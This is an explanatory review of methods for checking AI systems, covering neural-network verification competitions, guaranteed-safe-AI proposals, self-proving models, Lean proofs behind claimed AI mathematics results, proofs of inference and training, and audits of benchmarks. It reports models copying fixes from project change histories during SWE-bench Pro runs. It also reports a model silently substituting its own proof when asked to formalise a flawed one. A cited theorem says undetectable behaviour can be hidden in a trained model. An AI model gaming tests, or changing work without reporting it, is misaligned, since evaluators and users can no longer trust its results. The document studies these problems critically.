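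If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that covers a change of up to 0.58 in a single pixel. But if all the pixels in a million-pixel scan change equally, it covers only 0.00058 in each, far less than the 2% in the detector's specification. The user has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the user can claim with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.99993, which limits R to about 0.95. The guarantee applies to the majority vote rather than to the original network, and the vote is useful only if the network can classify noisy images.

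### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a complete solver called Reluplex and tested it on 45 networks designed to help drones avoid other aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for different turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

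These networks became the field's standard test. The competition uses ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three tools solved all 186. They proved the property in 139 problems and found a counterexample in the other 47. The 2026 competition also added 50 monotonicity properties, which require an output to move in one direction as an input increases, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50.

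Even a complete set of proofs about the advisories wouldn't show that the aircraft avoid each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft respond over many steps. Some tools therefore analyse a network together with the vehicle it controls. One of them, CORA, can check whether a car keeps a safe distance over a given period.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

The competition's organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost, and the people who propose each benchmark set the time limits for its problems. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Its results on some of the benchmarks show how uneven that figure is:

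| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
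| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network in the competition wasn't the hardest to verify, partly because some of the properties to be proved about it allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are difficult to verify because they use more complicated functions than ReLU. The competition's transformers classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly and have only two or three layers, while large language models have billions of parameters.

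The 94% also depends on how people chose the problems. The tool developers vote on which benchmarks to include, and the designers of some benchmarks remove the easy cases. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on a less selective set of 60,000 problems, 10,000 for each of six image classifiers. It left 5% of all the problems and 14% of those for the hardest network unsolved with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

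Kaulen had trained these six networks in a way that makes them easier to verify but less accurate. One network was trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, or about 3%, in each pixel's brightness. It classified 57% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 35% of the test images that no such change would alter the correct classification. Ordinary classifiers get more than 90% of the same images right but have no such proofs.

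Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong verdicts. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Its success suggests that AI can do some of the work of building verifiers, but people then need a reason to trust a verifier that a language model wrote.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers don't usually know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, any tool that reported a proof made a mistake. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

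In 2026, the organisers recorded 94 wrong verdicts for NeuralSAT (which came fourth), 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. They recorded 955 for a new tool called Agate, but the count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, and Agate's developer says a late bug corrupted them.

On the vision transformer benchmark, this check could miss many false proofs. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the winner proved 123. ACT also gave ten wrong verdicts on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed the cases for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but its 100% score doesn't establish that they are.

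Benchmarks with known answers are a better test of the tools. The logic puzzles are one example, and another benchmark contains hidden counterexamples that standard search methods tend to miss. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong verdicts on this second benchmark, and the winner's only error was also there. In the long term, the organisers want to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

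### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input and then subtracts 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic, an input of 1 gives an output of 1. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 is rounded to 100,000,000 and the output is 0. A valid proof about the exact network could therefore show that the output for this input is at least 0.5, even though the running program returns 0.

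The differences are usually much smaller, but they matter when a network only barely satisfies or violates a property. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. The winner solved 2,575 problems either way, but total wrong verdicts rose from 62 to 495 under the looser scoring. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which bases its claims on sampled inputs. Its developer calls these claims "high-confidence but unsound".

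Accepting near misses changes the problem, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another "disproved" it with an input that only nearly violates it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly. If its output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that reported a proof because of it. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. A user who needs a proof about the actual program needs a verifier that accounts for rounding, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

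### What the properties leave out

A detector can pass the brightness check and still miss tumours. A verifier may even prove that the detector misses a particular tumour in every slightly brighter or darker version of the scan.

The regions can also be very small. One benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, and the winner proved 93 of its 100 properties. *Trustworthy AI* suggests that for some vision tasks it would be more useful to prove that the answer stays the same when the image is rotated or darkened. That requires describing these changes mathematically.

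For language, even describing a small region is difficult. The sentence filters in the competition are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the lists. They required the filter to give every point in the box the same label. The winner found counterexamples in 61% of the boxes, but a point in a box may not correspond to any sentence. A proof may also fail to cover every rewording, because one that nobody generated could fall outside the box.

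These filters have only two possible outputs, but nobody can write down the set of good answers a chatbot could give to someone asking for advice about a divorce. People also disagree about what to require. *Trustworthy AI* points out that there are many reasonable definitions of fairness, some of them incompatible. A verifier could check a model against any one of them but couldn't determine which one a court or an employer should use.

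### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors proposed extending verification from a network's outputs to their effects on the world. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a certainty.

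The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. Under the programme's 2024 plan, advanced AI would help experts write the world model and the specification for a particular job, such as balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. The AI would then help produce a narrower system for that job and a proof that the system was safe.

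Critics object that the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate. Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the model, the chance of a serious accident is at most one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the overall bound is just over 1%, and a better proof can't bring it below 1%. In a small example from the competition, one network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, and a second network generates those images from the aircraft's position. The winner proved 59 of the 60 properties and found a counterexample to the other. But the proofs cover only the images that the second network can generate, and a real camera might produce different ones.

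Proponents reply that a world model can include a range of possibilities, so the guarantee holds if the truth lies anywhere in that range. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup system when they diverge. Both measures help, but a wider range makes properties harder to prove, and the monitor has to detect the problem before harm occurs. Someone also has to choose the range, and measurements can't always confirm that it contains the truth. The same difficulty applies to Colbrook and colleagues' conditions for learning a dynamical system.

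Proponents answer the specification objection by arguing that a system can be safe without being good at everything, so they need to describe only the harms to avoid. This argument is most convincing in engineering. For networks that help run electricity grids, the competition's properties include limits on voltage and on the power in each line, and the winner solved 68 of the 69 grid problems. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose assistant, which can cause harm by giving bad advice or helping with fraud, because nobody has a mathematical definition of either.

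The remaining dispute is about scale. Critics doubt that anyone can verify a model with billions of parameters when the best tools still fail on many problems involving transformers with 76,000. Proponents respond that nobody has to verify the large model itself. It could propose a plan or write a small controller, and the verifier would check only that output. Nobody would then need to understand how the large model works, provided that nothing it produces takes effect without passing the check.

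## Answers and models that come with a checkable proof

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so the verifier can be a short program. If that program is correct, users can rely on any answer that passes, regardless of who trained the model or how accurate it is on average.

### A certificate for a single answer

Suppose a language model states that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, meaning the largest whole number that divides both. As a certificate, it adds the numbers 4 and −5. The user, or a program a few lines long, makes two checks:

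- 18 divides both numbers, because 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18.
- 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18.

The first check shows that 18 is a common divisor of 252 and 198. The second shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18. A wrong answer always fails at least one of the checks. For example, 9 divides both numbers, but no whole-number combination of 252 and 198 equals 9. The number 36 equals 8 × 252 − 10 × 198, but it doesn't divide 198.

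For some claims nobody knows a certificate this short, but the checker can ask questions instead. Suppose a woman tells a colour-blind man that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. She can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but has to guess if they don't, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. Adi Shamir proved that such proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though the system that answers the questions may need enormous computing power.

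### Self-Proving models

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a small language model to convince a checker of this kind. They start with a task that has a precisely defined right answer for every input, and a verification algorithm V that people write by hand. The model gives an answer, V asks it one or more questions, and V then accepts or rejects. There are two guarantees:

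- Soundness: for every input and every wrong answer, V accepts with at most a small probability fixed in advance. This is true whatever model gives the answer, even one with unlimited computing power that has been built to fool V.
- Verifiability: on inputs from a stated population, the model gives the right answer and convinces V with at least a stated probability.

V's soundness holds for each input separately, whereas the model's verifiability is only an average over inputs. This makes distribution shift much less dangerous. If the inputs change, the model may prove fewer of its answers correct, but V still accepts almost no wrong answers.

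Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In Transcript Learning, the model learns to imitate records of conversations that ended with V accepting. An annotated version adds the intermediate steps of the calculation. For 252 and 198, one way to find the certificate is to divide repeatedly:

252 = 1 × 198 + 54, 198 = 3 × 54 + 36, 54 = 1 × 36 + 18, 36 = 2 × 18.

Working backwards, 18 = 54 − 36 = 4 × 54 − 198 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. A model has difficulty producing 4 and −5 in one step, but each of these steps is easy. The second method is reinforcement learning. The model produces its own answers and proofs, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that V accepts.

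The researchers tested both on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, using a model with 6.3 million parameters.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The ordinary model is the most accurate, but a user can't tell which two answers in a thousand are wrong. With the annotated version, V accepts 96 answers in 100, and the user can rely on all of them. Two or three of the four that V rejects are also right, but the user has to settle all four another way.

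Any computer can calculate greatest common divisors without a neural network, so the experiment only tests the principle. Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning converges only under mathematical conditions that the training of neural networks doesn't usually meet. The larger restriction is that someone has to be able to write the verifier V. No program can check "this scan shows a tumour" in the same way, because the right answer depends on what is in the patient's body and not just on the pixels.

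### What Lean checks

Mathematics is the largest real case of AI output that comes with a checkable proof, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof and can write proofs in a form that a program can check. Lean, the proof assistant they currently use most with AI, has a small core program, called the kernel, which confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the steps before it. A language model can try thousands of flawed arguments, and the user sees only one that passes the kernel's check.

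A person still has to check for gaps and extra assumptions. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step and continue with the rest. In August 2026, according to Quartz, OpenAI released Lean proofs of ten longstanding problems with no "sorry" in the files. The absence of "sorry" is not quite enough, because an author can also declare a new axiom, and adding the axiom 0 = 1 would make it possible to prove anything. Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, and most ordinary mathematics needs no more than three standard ones, so this check takes seconds.

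Checking whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant is harder. Suppose a textbook lets n be the smallest whole number for which the equation x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers from 0 upwards. There is no such n, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so any later claim about n is meaningless. But Lean's library defines the smallest element of an empty set of these numbers as 0. A translation into Lean can therefore set n = 0 and prove facts about it without an error message. This example comes from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), which also gives a simpler one. If a program changes "there are infinitely many odd numbers" to "there are infinitely many prime numbers" and proves that, Lean will accept the proof even though it proves the wrong statement.

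The amount of work this leaves depends more on the statement than on the length of the proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but the theorem is only that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is more than 2. A few lines of Lean can express that, and many people could check them. A statement about fluids or quantum fields depends on many more definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change its meaning.

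Using a second AI to check the meaning has worked badly at least once. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 verified Lean declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. One Lean user looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find any formalised statement without a fatal error.

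### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

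About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to repository figures reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A company representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that about 50% were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures may count different things, but either way, readers have to judge around half of the results from the written argument alone.

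A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, with changes that included repairing proofs, correcting claims and updating a citation. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 released, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read them all carefully in a day.

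Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He thinks OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve. A Lean proof of the right statement establishes a result however many attempts came before it, but the failures matter for judging the other results. If a model writes thousands of arguments and its developers publish the ones that look convincing, some of those will be wrong, just as the best score among 1,000 models on a test is partly due to luck.

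The Lean proofs don't necessarily cover the results specialists care about most. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one had a formal proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

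### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that such a flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find the proof. Another model then spent 17 hours writing a proof in Lean.

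OpenAI published the Lean proof and a 166-page paper. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans".

Bastounis and colleagues then compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they contain different proofs. A small example of theirs shows why. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a wrong proof, and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The wrong proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean verified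 the statement even though the original argument was wrong.

If developers accept any Lean proof of the right statement, the model's proof can differ from the written proof it uses as a guide. The model keeps revising its attempt until Lean accepts it. If a step in the written proof is wrong or hard to formalise, the model can replace it, and nothing in the procedure reports the change.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives. The paper's version requires control of m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5. The Lean theorem is weaker because it assumes more. In a later step, which bounds the effect of pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper at these two points, not that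 the paper is wrong there.

Someone who wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the Lean proof, as long as its statement and definitions are right. But a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative bound in her own work is relying on prose that perhaps no person or program has fully checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

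The claim therefore has strong but incomplete support. Lean has accepted a proof, and the experts who have commented mostly believe the result. As of September, the Clay Institute had not accepted the result, and an article in late November still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only Millennium problem solved.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on translation into Lean. A text may define a number whose existence depends on an unsolved problem, as in a harder version of the x + y = n example. A faithful translator has to decline when the number doesn't exist, but no algorithm can always tell whether it does. They show that such problems can need any number of successive limits, so the Solvability Complexity Index of translation in general is infinite. Like the theorem about the disc, this is a worst-case result, and few textbooks contain such definitions. The mismatches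 in the Navier–Stokes paper arose simply because nobody required the two proofs to agree.

### Who confirmed the statement?

In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of another Millennium problem, that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five physicists then checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the formalisation has around a million lines, and that OpenAI has not shared the 1,147-page written proof. The physicists said they don't claim to fully understand that proof. They didn't need to, because Lean's kernel checks the steps and they only had to read the statement and its definitions. But OpenAI convened the committee, so an independent reading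 of the statement would still be useful.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean. James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. Reports differ on who has checked it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* said specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it. Three days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said no outsider had yet reported confirming that the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis. Both could be true if the specialists had only run the code through Lean's checker.

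Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted their own Navier–Stokes paper that day, about a fluid with no outside force acting on it. According to the paper's repository, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they have not yet released. Until they release it, others can check only the part of the argument that doesn't use it.

### Programs with proofs

A program can also come with a proof that it meets a specification. If a language model writes a program to sort a list of numbers, the specification might require that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, so the specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A user with a valid proof that the program meets both requirements can know that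 its output is right without reading or testing the code.

In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a set of 12,504 formal specifications and tested how often language models could write programs that provably meet them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof search, but on only 27% of those in Lean. These rates are probably out of date, given that a year later a model wrote the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes in 17 hours. Even with better models, someone still needs to read the specification, because the proof doesn't cover anything the specification omits, such as the program's running time.

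### Checking a seller's claim about a model

When nobody can write a checker for individual answers, a buyer may still be able to check a claim about the whole model, such as "this detector is wrong on 3% of your patients' scans". Testing this directly takes many labelled scans, which are expensive. In 2021, Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification, named after "probably approximately correct", the usual standard in learning theory. It lets the buyer leave most of the testing work to the seller without having to trust the seller.

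Suppose a hospital wants to know the detector's error rate to within about a percentage point. It collects 18,400 unlabelled scans from its own patients, mixes in 300 whose diagnoses it already knows from biopsies, and asks the vendor for the true diagnosis of every scan. The vendor can't tell which diagnoses the hospital already knows. By the rule of three, if the vendor gives false diagnoses for 1% of the scans or more, the 300 known scans have at least about a 95% chance of revealing it. If it gives fewer, the false diagnoses shift the measured error rate by less than a point. So with only 300 labels of its own, the hospital gets almost the same precision as it would with 18,400.

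In general, for a margin η, the seller labels about 1/η² cases and the buyer needs about 1/η labels. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) describes even this many labels as prohibitive when each one requires a physical experiment. The simple version above also rejects an honest seller whose radiologists make occasional mistakes, so a practical version would have to tolerate a few disagreements. Although the detector passes with its true error rate, that rate is still an average over patients.

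The full framework covers a stronger claim, that no model in a given class would do much better than the one for sale. This is harder to check because the buyer has to learn something about models that the seller hasn't shown. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) proves that for a broad group of protocols, the number of statistical questions the buyer has to ask grows exponentially with the square root of the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied the models in the class are. So no protocol in this group can check the claim with only a few questions when the class is very flexible.

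### Two competing sellers

A buyer can manage with a single label when there are two sellers with opposite interests. Canetti and colleagues call this refereed learning. In their example, a researcher wants to choose between two models that predict how proteins interact, and each true answer requires an expensive laboratory experiment. A different seller backs each model, and at least one seller is honest, but the researcher doesn't know which.

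In the simplest protocol, the researcher picks a random sample of proteins and asks both backers for each protein's true answer and both models' predictions. If the backers agree on everything, all their answers are right, because one of them is honest. If they disagree anywhere, the researcher picks one disagreement and settles it herself, with one experiment or one run of a model. Whoever was wrong was dishonest, so she uses the other backer's answers for the whole sample. She can then count each model's errors and choose the better one.

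A random sample isn't enough when both models are very accurate. If they differ on only one protein in a million, the researcher would need to sample about a million proteins to see one difference, even though one model might make twice as many errors as the other. Canetti and colleagues give a protocol in which the models' backers help her draw proteins at random from those on which the models differ, with checks that keep the draw fair. In the basic setting, where every input is equally likely and an answer is either right or wrong, the chosen model's error rate is very likely to be at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. The researcher chooses ε and still checks only one case herself. For other ways of measuring error and other mixtures of inputs, the factor rises to 3 + ε.

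To reach this precision, backers who know nothing special about the models may have to do work that grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. Canetti and colleagues show that no general protocol can avoid this, assuming that certain well-known problems are as hard as computer scientists believe. The researcher also has to know how likely each input is and be able to test any input she chooses. If she can only collect random labelled cases, she again needs at least about 1/η of them for a margin η.

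A less demanding compromise allows a little of both kinds of error. For η = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, ignoring constant factors, the researcher draws 500 proteins, and the backers need the true answer for only five.

One backer must be right as well as honest. Competition gives each company a reason to expose the other's errors, but not errors they share. If both companies take their "true" answers from the same faulty database, they will agree, and the researcher will never do the experiment that would have revealed the mistake.

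### Certificates that any buyer can check

Both of these methods require the seller to answer questions from each buyer. With Ngo and Kim's method, a seller can instead publish a model with one certificate, which any buyer can check later against their own data.

Their method applies to training procedures that work from averages over the data. For example, each step might compute how the average error would change if one of the model's numbers went up slightly, and use the result to choose the next step. The certificate is the list of these averages. A buyer reruns the procedure with the listed values to find out what each average measures, then uses her own data to check whether every value is accurate to within a tolerance τ. If they all are, the procedure could have produced the published model from her population, so the model comes with the same guarantee as if she had trained it herself.

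Checking needs far less data than training. When each of k questions depends on earlier answers, training can fit chance patterns in the sample, and the best methods need roughly √k/τ² cases to prevent this. The buyer has all the questions before she looks at her data, so she needs only about log(k)/τ² cases. With a million questions and τ = 0.01, the seller needs about 10 million cases and the buyer about 140,000, again leaving out constant factors.

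The guarantee holds even if the seller's data doesn't resemble the buyer's. If a hospital's patients differ from the seller's in a way that affects the replies, the check fails and the hospital learns that the certificate doesn't apply to it. This is an advantage over a test score, which gives no such warning. However, the method's promise that an honest certificate will pass holds only when the two populations are the same.

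The buyer saves data but not computing time, since she has to rerun the procedure. The certificate also grows with the number of questions. A network with a billion parameters, trained for a million steps, could need 10¹⁵ replies, which would fill about a petabyte. For procedures that use random numbers, the proof also assumes that cheaters have limited computing power and that a standard cryptographic function behaves like an ideal source of randomness, and it allows only a fixed number of rounds of fresh random numbers. The results are theorems, and buyers are unlikely to receive such a certificate with a large language model soon.

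### Proofs that a particular model ran

A vendor can use a cryptographic proof of inference to show that it ran the model it advertised. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the model with those weights produced that output from the customer's input. The customer can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights or rerunning the model.

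A proof of inference doesn't show that the answer is true, so it is useful mainly alongside other evidence. For example, if a hospital has tested a detector, or an outside body has approved it, the proof shows that today's result came from that same detector.

Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang proved a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. An ordinary run of that size takes around a second on a good graphics processor, so the proof took something like a thousand times as long. The technique requires whole numbers, so the vendor has to round the model's calculations first, and the proof applies to the rounded model. Using a processor that signs a statement of which program it ran takes less computation, but then the customer has to trust the processor's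 manufacturer and its security.

A vendor that runs the model it advertised could still have trained that model dishonestly. In 2022, Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can hide behaviour in a model that no efficient test will find. Proofs of training address part of this problem by showing that a model came from a stated procedure and a committed set of data. They take even more computation than proofs of inference. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that proving each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters took about 15 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than three months, although anyone could check the final proof in a fraction of a second. Newer systems may well be faster, but a proof of training still wouldn't show that the data were accurate.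 If radiologists had mislabelled a tenth of the scans used to train a detector, a proof that the vendor trained it on those scans would still be valid.

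## Audits of benchmarks and of published findings

Wrong labels also appear in the benchmarks that developers use to rank AI models, and some benchmarks have worse faults. In 2025 and 2026, several groups rechecked well-known benchmarks question by question. Other researchers have rerun published experiments that rely on learned predictors, or compared the results with what specialists already knew.

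### Coding tests that reject correct programs

In SWE-bench, a model must repair a real fault in an open-source Python project. It gets a description of the fault and the code from before a programmer fixed it, but not the tests. Its repair counts as correct only if it passes all of the tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as a cleaner set, SWE-bench Verified.

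By early 2026, the best score on this set had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tests were at fault for the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, a repair passes only if it matches details that the description leaves out. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that gives the function another name will fail. In another 26, the tests check for features that the description does not ask for. The other seven have miscellaneous faults.

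OpenAI picked the 138 audited problems because a model had failed them, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the other 362. The audit does show that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty. The 138 would also have included few problems with tests that are too lax, because models usually pass those.

Overly strict tests make models look worse than they are, but leaked answers make them look better. The problems come from public projects, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about every task. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs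 or descriptions word for word. On tasks with overly strict tests, a model that has memorized the original repair can therefore score higher than one that is better at programming.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The other 445 tasks didn't get this review, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

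A model could honestly score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because it can still pass some of the broken ones. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. Only 482 tasks are outside the engineers' list of 249 broken ones, so it must have passed at least 105 tasks on that list. Some of those tasks had tests that were too lax, which the engineers gave as the main fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. In the others, the model may have guessed the unstated requirement, remembered it or looked it up, or the engineers may have judged the task too harshly.

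Models did look up some answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, the programming-tool company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful repairs. When Cursor sealed the change histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14 points without them, so it could apparently solve most of those problems anyway. Cursor has a competing model, but it reported a similar drop for that model.

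### Errors in the answer key

The FrontierMath benchmark consists of unpublished problems that can take a mathematician hours or days to solve. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to some of the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Human reviewers then checked the flags. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

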